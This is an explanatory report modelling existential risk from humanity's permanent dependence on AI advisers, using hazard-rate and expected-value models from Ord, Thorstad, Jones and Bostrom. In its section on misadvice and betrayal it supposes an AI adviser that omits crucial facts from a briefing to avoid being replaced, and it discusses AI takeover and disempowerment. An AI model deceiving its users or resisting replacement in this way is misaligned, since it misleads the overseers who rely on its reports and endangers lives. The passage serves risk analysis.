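# Hazard-Rate Models of Permanent Dependence on AI Advice

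## Existential risk per century and the place of AI advice in it

Hazard-rate models of existential risk use the chance of catastrophe in each century to estimate how long humanity is likely to last. Philosophers and economists use them to estimate the value of the future, and so how much good it does to lower the risk today. Some expect advanced AI to lower the risk, partly by giving governments and other institutions better advice than human experts can. But the advice may be wrong on a matter of survival, or the systems that give it may work against the people who rely on them. A civilization that never stops relying on these systems faces both risks in every century.

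### Hazard rates and survival

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) counts an unrecoverable collapse of civilization and an inescapable dystopia as such losses. A war that killed billions but left survivors able to rebuild would not be an existential catastrophe.

The hazard rate is the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given period, if none has happened before it. The period can be a month, as in the economic model of AI development that Gan (2026) sets out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, or a century, as in most writing on the long-term future. The survival probability is the chance of getting through every period up to some date. To find it, one multiplies the chances of surviving each period. If h₁ is the hazard in the first century, h₂ in the second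 and so on, the chance of surviving n centuries is

(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ),

and if the hazard has the same value h throughout, this becomes (1 − h)ⁿ. A constant 1% per century gives 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about a 37% chance of surviving 100 centuries. Over 1,000 centuries the chance drops to about one in 23,000. A typical mammalian species lasts around a million years, according to Ord. For humanity to have an even chance of matching that under a constant hazard, the hazard would have to be about 0.007% per century.

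When hazards are small, Gan adds them up over time to get a cumulative hazard H and approximates the survival probability as e⁻ᴴ. For one hundred centuries at 1% each, H is 1, so the survival probability is e⁻¹, again about 37%.

A risk of extinction that seems negligible per year can be substantial over a century or more. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction per year. *Extinction risk and longtermism* points out that this implies only about a 90% chance of surviving one century and less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years.

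### The time of perils

Ord estimates that existential risk was about one in a hundred in the twentieth century and is about one in six in this century. Both figures are his own judgments, which he offers as open to revision. If the risk were one in six every century, humanity would more likely than not suffer an existential catastrophe within four centuries. Ord calls this level of risk unsustainable and infers that the present period will be short, because humanity will either reduce the risk within a small number of centuries or destroy itself.

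The term "time of perils" comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan's *Pale Blue Dot* (1994). Sagan imagined a progression that might occur on many planets. Intelligent creatures discover science, which gives them the power to wreck their world. Some civilizations limit what they may do and survive this period, while others perish. The time of perils hypothesis applies this idea to humanity. In the version that matters for the value of the future, existential risk is high now and will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. The risk per century that remains afterwards is the post-peril risk.

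Longtermists, who give great moral weight to the effects of present actions on the far future, have a particular need for the hypothesis that today's high existential risk is temporary. Many of them accept the astronomical value thesis, which holds that the best available ways to reduce existential risk today have astronomical expected value. Many also think that the risk is high. The philosopher David Thorstad, the hypothesis's main critic, argues in *High risk, low reward* that this second belief undermines the first, although it seems to support it. If the risk is high in every century, averting a catastrophe in this one mostly leaves humanity to face the dangers of the next. At a constant 20% risk per century, the expected future is worth only four centuries like ours. Longtermists can therefore keep both beliefs only if the high risk is temporary, and Thorstad finds that the perilous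 period must also be short and the risk after it very low.

Ord uses the term "existential security" for a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. *What is existential security?* states that this requires the yearly risk either to keep trending downwards indefinitely or to be extremely low and roughly stable, because even a very small constant risk makes catastrophe practically certain given enough time.

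### Why other risks might shrink

The longtermist researcher Carl Shulman argued briefly for expecting such a state in a September 2022 comment on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, which reproduces the comment in its *Time of perils* entry. Shulman thinks it "quite likely" that the rate of existential catastrophe approaches zero within a few centuries if civilization survives. He gives seven reasons, among them that wealth and technology would protect people from natural disasters, and that cheap detection, barriers and sterilization would stop biological threats. Advanced technology would also let countries that stayed out of a nuclear war survive the nuclear winter. Production would become local, with short supply chains that can regrow after a disruption, and settlements in space would limit the reach of any local disaster.

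The remaining two reasons are about AI. Aligned AI, meaning AI whose aims match those of the people it serves, would block threats from misaligned AI. Advanced technology would also make policies stable. Shulman's example is AI police systems that enforce a treaty against wars of mass destruction for billions of years.

Shulman's list comes from a forum comment, and each item would need its own argument. Thorstad disputes the item about space, arguing, according to a *Summary* of his paper, that spreading to other planets does little against bioterrorism or misaligned AI, the risks that worry people most. If Shulman is broadly right about natural disasters, pathogens and war, however, the AI systems that keep the peace and keep the other dangers low are permanent, and any risk they carry remains after the other risks are gone.

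Relying on AI advice can account for most of the existential risk that remains after the period of peril. This report calls that part of the risk the adviser hazard, which is not an established term. As an illustration, suppose the adviser hazard is 1% per century and all other risks together have fallen to 0.01%. The chance of surviving 100 centuries is then about 36%. Removing all the other risks would raise that chance by less than half a percentage point, while removing the adviser hazard would raise it to 99%.

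Supporters of the AI route sometimes avoid this problem by defining aligned AI as harmless. In *Charting the precipice*, Bernard (2023) reconstructs a view that he finds fairly common among people who worry about AI: aligned AI ends the time of perils because it can deal with every other existential threat and is, by definition, no threat itself. Bernard breaks the case into 18 premises and thinks it reasonable to give their conjunction a low probability. One requirement is that AI systems be powerful enough to solve the other risks and "keep them solved indefinitely". Under this definition, an aligned adviser has a hazard of zero, but a civilization relies on a system because it believes the system is aligned, and that belief can be false or become false later.

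### When dependence becomes permanent

Dependence on AI advice is permanent when people follow AI recommendations in the decisions that survival depends on and have no other source that could replace the AI advisers. A health ministry also relies on its epidemiologists, but it can dismiss them and ask others.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make a similar distinction. On their account, delegation alone does no lasting damage as long as people keep effective decision rights, options for replacement, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. They fear a gradual sequence in which authority over important matters passes to AI systems, human agency wears away, and the realistic means of restoring it disappear. This could happen without an acute disaster.

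Sienicki and Sienicki treat the end of that sequence, permanent human disempowerment, as an existential catastrophe even if people go on living in comfort. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use a narrower definition in *AI Survival Stories*. They include extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but exclude a loss of control in which AI systems hold political power and still leave people a good deal of autonomy in their personal lives.

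The disagreement matters for the adviser hazard. If having irreplaceable advisers already amounts to disempowerment, the catastrophe has happened and there is no hazard left to calculate. The hazard is of interest when people cannot do without the advisers but still choose their own aims and can reject recommendations. They still have an open future, which they risk losing in every period.

The right to reject a recommendation may be worth less than it seems. Ord describes how, on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American warships used depth charges to try to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The submarine was out of radio contact, and its captain, who thought war might already have begun, ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. The political officer consented. Their agreement would have been enough on any of the other three submarines in the group, but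 B-59 happened to carry the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused. Arkhipov had both the formal power to refuse and the experience to judge the situation. People who have taken AI advice for many generations could keep the power to refuse it but lose the experience they need to judge it.

### Misadvice and betrayal

Advice can lead to catastrophe in two ways that need separate treatment. Misadvice is catastrophic advice that an adviser gives through error or ignorance, without intent to harm. Betrayal is catastrophic advice or action by an AI adviser that pursues aims its users would reject.

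The missile crisis was also a near case of misadvice from human advisers. President Kennedy's advisers drew up plans for air strikes on the 48 missiles discovered in Cuba and for a full invasion. American leaders assumed that a conventional attack would meet a conventional response. They did not know that the Soviet Union had delivered 158 nuclear warheads, more than 90 of them tactical weapons meant to destroy an invasion fleet before it could land. Nor did they know that Khrushchev had at first left the decision to fire these to the local commander. Ord concludes that an invasion would probably have met a nuclear strike on American forces, and that full-scale nuclear war would very likely have followed. He also warns against equating such a war with the end of humanity, so even this example falls short of an existential catastrophe. But it shows that competent, well-meaning advisers can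 recommend a disastrous course because they lack one fact.

A slightly different case would be betrayal. Suppose an AI system prepares the briefing and its data include the tactical warheads, but it leaves them out because the government plans to replace it and a war would end that plan. The text of the briefing and its consequences might be identical in the two cases.

A system can betray its users in this sense without being conscious or hating them. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that continued operation, resources and freedom of action can help a system pursue almost any objective, so a badly specified one may be enough, though they add that not every capable system must seek these things. A system whose bad objective came from an innocent mistake still counts as betraying its users, because they would reject that objective if they understood it.

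Misadvice and betrayal need different remedies. Better information and greater ability should make misadvice rarer, at least on questions that resemble those the adviser has handled before. They don't make betrayal rarer, and they make it easier for a betrayal to succeed. The taxonomy in *AI Survival Stories* mainly addresses betrayal. Two of its four routes to survival over a few thousand years involve extremely powerful AI. In one, the systems' goals keep them from destroying humanity. In the other, people reliably detect and disable the systems with destructive goals. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne doubt the second route, since arbitrarily powerful systems would need arbitrarily reliable safety mechanisms. Neither route guards against an adviser that has good goals but a false belief about Cuba.

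### What existing models leave out

Thorstad's criticism of the time of perils does not settle any of this, because he sets AI aside. He examines three other grounds for expecting risk to fall and finds them inadequate: growing wisdom, rising spending on safety as societies get richer, and settlement of other planets. In his paper's seventh footnote, he mentions the argument that AI might end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks. He declines to address it because he considers the questions it raises too difficult to cover in a paper.

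Thorstad confirmed in replies to readers on the EA Forum that he was leaving the matter open. He added that being right about AI becomes more important if the other versions of the hypothesis fail. In his later work *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, he questions whether self-improving systems would sustain the accelerating growth that is supposed to lead to superintelligence. That bears on whether superintelligent advisers will exist, but leaves open how safe it would be to depend on them permanently.

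No published model appears to give AI advice its own hazard term. Models in the tradition of Ord and Thorstad use one figure for total risk in each century. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) comes closer in form, since it gives biotechnology a separate annual rate of added mortality during the time of perils. It treats transformative AI, meaning AI that dramatically transforms the economy, chiefly as an event that ends the period under study, and it assumes for its calculation that extinction is impossible once such AI exists. The model therefore does not cover the centuries of reliance on AI.

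*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers a world run by AI, again with one extinction hazard for all causes. In one scenario, which resembles misadvice, the AI's values become fixed before anyone realizes that growing consumption raises existential risk, so the danger is underestimated and countermeasures may never be taken. The hazard rises in proportion to the logarithm of consumption in one variant and towards a ceiling in another.

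Gan's model has the most explicit AI hazard. Part of it accrues for every month that a model of a given capability is in use, and the risk from a standing reliance on AI advisers might accrue in the same way. But the catastrophe Gan models is a loss of control through misalignment, during a takeoff that lasts 18 months at full speed. An analysis of permanent dependence has to take its structure from the models of total risk and its mechanisms from the work on AI. Hazard rates meant for a takeoff are harder to apply to a century. Gan cites a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to cap the existential risk from each frontier company at, for example, 1% a month. One company at that cap would leave humanity an 83% chance of surviving an 18-month takeoff, but only about six chances in a million of surviving a century.

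## Whether reliance on AI is a one-time risk or a standing one

Reliance on AI advisers, unlike an AI takeoff, may never end. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called standing risks "state risks" and one-time risks "step risks". Ord calls step risks "transition risks".

### State risks and transition risks

A state risk comes from being in a certain state, and a transition risk comes from moving into a new one. According to the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* entry, cumulative state risk grows with time spent in the state. If nobody deflects asteroids, one of a given size is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A transition risk begins only when the transition does, and its total does not generally depend on how long the transition takes.

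If a transition has a risk of p, the chance of surviving it is 1 − p, however long civilization lasts afterwards. A civilization that goes through a dangerous launch of AI and then relies on AI advisers, at a constant hazard of a per century, faces both kinds of risk. Its chance of lasting n centuries is

(1 − p) × (1 − a)ⁿ.

Suppose the launch carries a 10% risk and reliance adds a 0.1% risk in each century. Reliance would take about 105 centuries to reduce the chance of survival by the same factor as the launch. After 1,000 centuries, the chance of survival would be 33%, compared with 90% if the launch had been the only risk.

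One technology can involve both a transition and a lasting state. People invented nuclear weapons once, but the danger of nuclear war continues for as long as the weapons exist. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) classes nuclear war as a state risk and cites Ord's estimate that it has about a one in 1,000 chance per century of causing an existential catastrophe. If that rate never changed, the cumulative probability would reach 50% after about 700 centuries.

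A first launch of superintelligence looks more like a one-time transition than a standing risk, and the EA Forum entry names AI as perhaps the clearest example of a transition. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* estimates that if natural hazards were the only other existential risk, delaying the launch by one year would lower AI risk by about 1% and raise natural risk by only 0.0001%. This comparison covers the dangers of waiting and of the launch itself, but not how dangerous the world is once people depend on the AI.

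Bostrom's working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares launching superintelligence to heart surgery. The patient may die on the operating table, but without the operation the disease will eventually be fatal. In the simplest model, people now alive can expect 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 if they survive its launch, because medicine would keep everyone's mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching immediately then raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that AI kills everyone is below about 97%.

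A heart transplant is a closer comparison for permanent dependence. A patient who survives the operation usually has to take drugs for life to prevent rejection, and the drugs carry their own risks. Bostrom expects an aligned superintelligence to advise people on the likely consequences of world-scale decisions, so his patient may also face a continuing risk after the operation. Adding an adviser hazard of 1% per century to his model would cut life expectancy after the launch from 1,400 years to about 1,230, but would lower the acceptable launch risk only from 97.1% to 96.7%. People now alive could almost ignore a hazard of that size, but a civilization that hopes to last 100 centuries could not. Bostrom confines the paper to the interests of existing people and leaves those of future generations to later work.

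Daily reliance on advisers fits the definition of a state risk, since each additional century of advice brings more chances for a disastrous recommendation. One could also describe it as a long series of small transitions, one for each decision, and the result is the same if the failures are independent. For example, a thousand major decisions per century, each with a one in 100,000 chance of catastrophe, amount to a hazard of about 1% per century.

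### The sail example

In an online exchange on Thorstad's work, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt and a writer who uses the name titotal disagreed about whether AI is a state risk or a transition risk. Cotton-Barratt compares a state risk to the chance of falling off the side of a boat at a random moment, and a transition risk to the chance of falling in while putting up the sail, which has to be done only once. He thinks most AI risk is transition risk.

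He works through an example in which putting up the sail has a 50% chance of being fatal, there is essentially no other danger, and nobody knows when the attempt will come. He estimates the timing with Laplace's rule of succession, which gives an event that has not occurred in m past periods a 1/(m + 2) chance of occurring in the next. He starts counting one century ago, so m = 1 and the chance of an attempt in the coming century is 1/3. The risk for the coming century is half of that, 1/6, or a little over 16%.

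If the century passes without an attempt, the chance of one in the next century is 1/4, then 1/5, and so on. The chance that there has still been no attempt when the nth century begins is 2/(n + 1). Multiplying this by the chance of an attempt in that century, 1/(n + 2), and by the 50% risk gives the chance that the catastrophe happens in century n:

1 / ((n + 1)(n + 2)).

The chance is 1/6 for the first century, 1/12 for the second, 1/20 for the third and about 0.01% for the hundredth. The chances over all centuries add up to exactly one half, which is the risk of the single attempt.

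This smooth decline describes the expectations of someone today who does not know when the attempt will happen. The crew itself faces a 50% gamble until the attempt, and afterwards is either dead or safe. A constant risk of one in six per century begins at the same level but makes long-term survival much less likely. The chance of surviving ten centuries is 58% in the sail example and 16% under the constant risk. For 100 centuries, the figures are 51% and about one in 80 million. An estimate for the present century alone, such as Ord's one in six, is compatible with both the sail example and the constant risk.

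Titotal thinks the metaphor obscures more than it helps. Society has always been in transition, so anyone who expects risk to collapse after this particular change has to explain why it is different. The invention of nuclear weapons was also a transition, and it left a permanent danger that rises and falls with geopolitics. Titotal sees no reason to expect future technologies to be different.

Cotton-Barratt accepts that nuclear war is better understood as a state risk, and that his sail analogy is not evidence that risk will fall. He offers the analogy as a way to discuss a danger whose timing is much less certain than its size. He also allows for a state risk within a transition, such as a freak wave that washes someone overboard while the sail is going up. Gan's takeoff has this structure, with a separate hazard for each month.

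Titotal's more damaging question is why the best arrangement people can find should have almost no risk rather than a lasting risk of, say, 1%. Cotton-Barratt agrees that the risk might last and that the future would then probably not be very large, but he thinks even a chance of reaching a safer arrangement can be enough to act on. Permanent reliance on fairly good advisers could be the best arrangement people can find and still carry a lasting risk. The sail metaphor would apply to it only if it stayed safe without anyone working to keep it safe.

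Another participant in the exchange disputes even the nuclear case, arguing that over a longer period nuclear risk looks like a transition, because the area that the world's arsenals could destroy has shrunk and richer societies can better withstand a nuclear winter. This participant puts the current risk of human extinction from nuclear war at about six in a trillion per year. That is more than a million times lower than Ord's estimate, though Ord also counts catastrophes that leave survivors. But Cotton-Barratt and titotal agree that a steadily declining state risk can have the same effect as a transition.

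### How published models treat AI

The economist Charles Jones models AI as a one-time gamble. In the fuller of the two models that Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, sets out, a planner decides whether to adopt the technology. With probability δ, everyone dies at the moment of adoption. Otherwise people enjoy faster growth and perhaps longer lives, and AI never threatens them again. The planner should adopt AI if

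(1 − δ) × (welfare with AI) > (welfare without AI).

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones calculates that if AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year, the highest acceptable δ is about 35% when the utility of consumption is nearly logarithmic. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, extra consumption loses its value faster, and the highest acceptable δ drops to 4.9%. If AI also halves mortality, that 4.9% rises to 29%.

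A standing risk from relying on AI advice would hardly change these results. In Jones's baseline, impatience and ordinary mortality together discount the future at 2% a year. A hazard of 1% per century adds about 0.01 percentage points a year, which lowers the value of the future with AI by roughly half of 1%. Treating the risk as a one-time gamble is a reasonable simplification at that discount rate, but not for longtermists, who discount the future much less.

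Jones's simpler model is closer to reliance on AI because the risk depends on how long people use the AI. If they run it for T years at an annual hazard of δ, they survive with probability e^(−δT). With 10% growth and a 1% annual hazard, a planner with logarithmic utility would run the AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, the planner would stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. At a 2% annual hazard, neither planner would start. For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once.

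People in this model keep their higher consumption forever after they switch the AI off. Some products of AI advice would last in the same way, such as a vaccine, which still works after the system that designed it is gone. But advice on how to handle the next crisis is useful only if the AI is still available when the crisis comes.

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) model state risk and transition risk separately and place Jones's AI model under transition risk. In their basic state-risk model, the hazard depends on the level of technology, so a civilization that stops at any level with a positive hazard is certain to suffer a catastrophe eventually. In transition models like Jones's, stopping is the safest choice, and the speed of development before that point doesn't affect the total risk. In a 2025 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner criticize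 the assumption in much of the literature that stagnation is perfectly safe, pointing out that risky technology may already exist. A civilization that stopped improving its AI advisers but kept using them would still be exposed to risk from them.

### What a pure transition would require

Reliance on AI advisers is a pure transition risk only if all of the danger lies in the launch. This requires that the advisers' aims are right at the start and never drift, that no new problem exceeds the advisers' competence, and that no untested successors replace them.

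The premise about initial aims concerns betrayal. If it is false, the catastrophe may still come much later, and *The Economics of p(doom)* allows for extinction well after an AI takeover. But a delay does not by itself turn a transition risk into a state risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the advisers have had bad aims from the start, and that advisers with bad aims have a 5% chance per century of finding an opportunity to act on them. The hazard in the first century is 0.5%. The total risk cannot exceed 10% over any length of time, and the chance of surviving 100 centuries is just over 90%. With a constant hazard of 0.5% per century, that chance would be 61%.

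The premise about drift also concerns betrayal, but it has to hold in every century. If good aims have some fixed chance per century of turning bad, the cumulative risk of betrayal keeps growing after a successful launch.

The premise about competence concerns misadvice. An adviser with perfect aims could still lack a crucial fact, as Kennedy's advisers did over Cuba. The premise would hold if new problems that threaten survival stopped arising. It might also hold if the advisers always recognized questions beyond their ability and people could safely wait for an answer, but in an emergency waiting can be as dangerous as a wrong answer.

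Replacing the advisers brings back both dangers on a smaller scale, since a new system may have bad aims or unfamiliar gaps in its knowledge. If a civilization replaces its advisers every 20 years and each change has a 0.2% chance of ending in catastrophe, the hazard is about 1% per century. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe a similar case, a future with a sequence of risky experiments. If such a sequence never ends and the risk is the same each time, it is as deadly as a constant state risk.

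The premises about competence and successors are in tension. A civilization that never replaces its advisers will one day ask very old systems about problems their designers did not foresee, but updating them requires trusting new systems, or old ones with new parts. Good engineering might make the launch safe, but the other three premises have to remain true for as long as people rely on the advice. Permanent reliance is therefore better modelled as a launch followed by a state risk, even if that risk turns out to be tiny.

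### If reliance ends

Reliance might last only a few centuries. If it lasts T centuries and the adviser hazard is a per century, the cumulative adviser hazard is a × T, which is finite for any a but can still be large. The chance of surviving five centuries is 95% at a hazard of 1% per century, but only 33% at 20%. On a scale of a million years, five centuries of reliance is short enough to count as a transition.

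The end date need not be known in advance. Suppose the adviser hazard is 1% per century and, after each century that civilization survives, there is a 10% chance that it stops relying on the advisers. The chance that they ever cause a catastrophe is about 9%. If the chance of stopping is only 1% per century, the risk of catastrophe rises to about 50%. The total risk depends on how likely people are to stop compared with how likely the advisers are to fail.

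Dependence on AI advisers would no longer be permanent if people could safely stop using them, which would require another source of judgment. People might keep enough experience by making some important decisions unaided, or use the advisers to build knowledge and simple tools that they can check for themselves.

The other dangers would also have to stay low without AI advice. Of the safeguards on Shulman's list, local production and barriers against disease could plausibly outlast the advisers, but AI police that enforce a peace treaty could not. If the advisers carry a 1% hazard per century and removing them raises all other risks to 5%, ending the reliance makes catastrophe more likely.

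People must also be able to stop relying on AI advice. *The Economics of p(doom)* gives two reasons to doubt that they could. Competition pushes firms and individuals to hand decisions to AI even when they would rather keep some discretion, and AI capabilities grow so much faster than human ones that its authors, Growiec and Prettner, expect a takeover to be irreversible. A takeover goes further than advice, but the competitive pressure would be similar. A country that gave up its AI advisers while its rivals kept theirs would be at a disadvantage in negotiations and in war, so countries would probably have to give them up together.

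## What a constant adviser risk does to the value of the future

If people rely on AI advisers permanently and the adviser hazard never changes, the expected value of the future is a simple sum. Ord set out the basic model in *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* (2014) and concluded that reducing existential risk has large but not overwhelming value. Thorstad extended the model in *High risk, low reward*, and his version needs only one change to include the advisers.

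### The Simple Model

Thorstad's Simple Model assumes that every century humanity survives has the same value v, that the risk of existential catastrophe is r in every century, and that nothing of value happens after a catastrophe. Century i adds v only if humanity survives every century up to and including it, which has a probability of (1 − r)ⁱ. The expected value of the future is therefore a geometric series:

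V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth 4v. At 1% it is worth 99v, and at 0.1% it is worth 999v.

Suppose an action cuts the risk in this century alone by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Survival is worth v for the century itself and v(1 − r)/r for everything after it, which adds up to v/r. The value of the action is

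fr × v/r = fv.

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Halving a 20% risk is ten times as likely to avert a catastrophe as halving a 2% risk, but the future it saves is only a tenth as long. Even eliminating this century's risk is worth only v, the value of one century. If a century is worth roughly ten billion lives, cutting the risk by a trillionth of its size is worth a hundredth of a life. Thorstad remarks that lifting several people out of poverty may do more good than that.

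High risk appears to weaken the case for reducing it even more when the cut is measured in percentage points. An absolute cut of size f is worth fv/r, so removing a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.005v when the risk is 20% and 0.5v when it is 0.2%.

### A safer period after the perils

In Thorstad's Time of Perils model, the risk is r for N centuries, including this one, and then drops to a constant post-peril level h. The future from that point on is worth V_SAFE = v(1 − h)/h. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is now worth

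fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + r(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ f V_SAFE.

The first term is the gain during the perilous period and never exceeds v. The second term can be much larger. It multiplies fr, the increase in the chance of surviving this century, by the chance of surviving the other N − 1 perilous centuries and by V_SAFE, the value of the future that follows.

With r = 20%, N = 2 and f = 10%, the second term is 0.016 × V_SAFE. The action is worth 1.6v if the post-peril risk is 1% per century, 16v if it is 0.1% and 160v if it is 0.01%. (The running text of *High risk, low reward* gives 160v for a risk of 0.1%, but the paper's own table and formula give 16v.)

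A longer perilous period reduces these values quickly. At a post-peril risk of 0.01%, the same action is worth 27v if the perils last ten centuries and 0.1v if they last fifty. Thorstad compares this to someone with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, it makes sense to spend a great deal on surviving it. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

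### Adding the adviser hazard

Post-peril risk has a background part b, from war, disease and everything else, and an adviser hazard a. If the two are independent, humanity survives a century with probability (1 − a)(1 − b), so the total hazard is

h = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) = a + b − ab.

For small risks, h is close to a + b. Since h is at least a, V_SAFE is at most v(1 − a)/a, however safe the rest of the world becomes. Advisers with a constant hazard of 1% limit the expected future after the perils to 99 centuries.

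The table uses a background risk of 0.01% per century. The last two columns give the value of cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth.

| Adviser hazard per century | Total hazard per century | V_SAFE | Value if the perils last 2 centuries | Value if the perils last 10 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 9,999v | 160v | 27v |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 4,999v | 80v | 14v |
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 908v | 15v | 2.5v |
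| 1% | 1.01% | 98v | 1.6v | 0.4v |
| 10% | 10.01% | 9v | 0.2v | 0.1v |

The action loses half its value if the advisers are exactly as dangerous as the rest of the world, and 99% of its value if the adviser hazard is 1%. Anyone who relies on AI advice to bring about a very low post-peril risk therefore needs the advice itself to be very safe.

### When centuries become more valuable

Later centuries may be worth more than this one because they have more people, or people with longer and better lives. Thorstad considers linear growth, where the Nth century from now is worth N times as much as the present one, and quadratic growth, where it is worth N² times as much. Under a constant risk r, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth fv/r with linear growth and fv(2 − r)/r² with quadratic growth. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is still worth only 0.5v with linear growth and 4.5v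 with quadratic growth.

Growth matters much more if the perils end. The next table shows the effect of growth for the two-century period of peril, again with r = 20% and f = 10%.

| Post-peril hazard h | Constant value | Linear growth | Quadratic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 162v | 32,000v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 16,000v | 32 million v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 1.6 million v | 32 billion v |

Dividing the hazard by ten multiplies the value of the action by ten if every century has the same value, by about a hundred if the value of each century grows linearly, and by about a thousand if it grows quadratically. The multiplier is larger with growth because a lower hazard adds later centuries, which are the most valuable. An error about the adviser hazard therefore matters more to someone who expects the future to keep improving.

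The table also weakens the case against astronomical value. Under quadratic growth, the action is worth 32,000 centuries like ours even if advisers carry a constant hazard of 1% per century. Much of that value comes from around 200 centuries from now. Humanity has about a 13% chance of lasting that long at this hazard, and a century would by then have to be worth 40,000 times as much as the present one.

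Thorstad gives reasons for caution about growth this fast. Demographic models project a shrinking population. Settling space at a constant speed in every direction could make value grow with the cube of time, but humanity would have to start soon and keep expanding for many centuries.

Value could instead grow rapidly and then stop growing. A reader commenting on Thorstad's forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* argues that civilization could reach at least a billion times the present value per century and then run out of room to expand. Thorstad agreed that assuming constant value would be a mistake and said he had not considered this kind of growth. *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán's technical report for the research organization Rethink Priorities, does model value that levels off at a cap.

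Once value reaches a cap, the constant-value formula applies again, with the cap in place of v. If every post-peril century is worth a billion times as much as this one, a 10% cut in today's risk is worth 1.6 billion v at an adviser hazard of 1%. It would be worth about 100 times more at 0.01%, but 1.6 billion v is already astronomical. A constant adviser hazard limits how many centuries humanity can expect, but whether it rules out astronomical value depends on how good a century can get.

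The expected value of the future is infinite if value grows exponentially forever and faster than the hazard reduces it. At a hazard of 1% per century, growth of slightly more than 1% per century is enough. Thorstad considers such growth implausible over the long run. If income per person grew at 2.1% a year from today's $12,000, it would exceed 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries. Muñoz Morán proves that the expected value of the future is finite if the hazard settles at any level above zero and value either levels off or grows no faster than some power of time. The ratio of each century's expected value to the previous one's then approaches 1 − h, which is less than one, so the series converges.

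### Advice worth taking without an astronomical future

The case for adopting AI advisers is much easier to make than the case for an astronomical future, and does not depend on it. Suppose that without advisers the risk stays at 20% per century forever, so the future is worth 4v. Adopting them carries a one-time risk of 10%, after which the total hazard is 1% per century, so the future is worth 0.9 × 99v, or about 89v. That is about 22 times the value without advisers, but the expected length of the future is still less than a hundred centuries.

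For a launch risk p, adoption is better if

(1 − p)(1 − h)/h > (1 − r)/r, which means h < (1 − p)r/(1 − pr).

With p = 10% and r = 20%, the break-even hazard is about 18% per century. Advisers with a hazard of 15% would fall below this threshold and leave an expected future of about five centuries. A government could be right to adopt them even though doing so would lend almost no support to the astronomical value thesis.

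Bostrom's launch condition in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has the same structure. In its general form, it requires the launch risk to be below 1 − m₁/m₀, where m₀ is the mortality rate without superintelligence and m₁ is the rate after a successful launch. Dividing m₁/m₀ by the improvement in the quality of life raises the acceptable risk. With hazards of 20% and 1% per century in place of the mortality rates, the formula gives an acceptable launch risk of 95%, compared with the exact figure of 96% in the century model. These figures are high mostly because the alternative is a 20% hazard every century.

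Readers of a *Summary* of Thorstad's paper disagreed about how much AI would reduce existential risk. Jeremy Gillen objected to the claim that no action today could keep risk extremely low for millions of years. He argued that people can probably influence how AI is built and that aligned AI should permanently reduce other existential risks. Titotal replied that AI might reduce them, but that expecting almost no risk for the rest of time was wishful thinking. Gillen may be right that the reduction would be permanent, and titotal may be right that it would be limited. If AI advice permanently cut the risk from 20% to 10% per century, the value of the future would rise from 4v to 9v, but humanity would still probably not survive seven centuries.

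### Temporary and permanent safety improvements

After the perils, people might find ways to make the advisers safer. Cutting the total hazard from h to (1 − f)h for P centuries is worth

[f/(1 − f)] × (v/h) × [1 − (1 − (1 − f)h)ᴾ].

When P is 1, this simplifies to fv, the Simple Model's result for one century. As P grows without limit, the last factor approaches 1, which leaves [f/(1 − f)] × v/h, Thorstad's result for a cut that applies to all centuries.

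At a hazard of 1% per century, halving the risk is worth 0.5v if the reduction lasts one century, 4.9v if it lasts ten, 39v if it lasts a hundred, and 100v if it is permanent. The reduction has to last about 138 centuries to be worth half as much as a permanent one.

Permanence helps much less if the risk stays high. Thorstad calculates that if the risk is 20% per century, cutting it by 10% in every future century is worth only five-ninths of v, and cutting it by 90% is worth 45v. He also doubts that institutions founded today, or their descendants, will still be reducing risk millions of years from now. Muñoz Morán thinks the effects of most actions are unlikely to last longer than 50 years, because political and technological changes wear them down and someone else would often have done the same thing a little later.

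Work on the safety of AI advisers could reduce the hazard temporarily or permanently. A safeguard that halves a hazard of 1% per century for 20 years, but is lost when that generation of advisers is replaced, is worth about 0.1v. A training method that every later generation inherits could be worth a thousand times as much. For a civilization that never stops using advisers, passing safety improvements on to later generations of advisers may matter more than making any one generation extremely safe.

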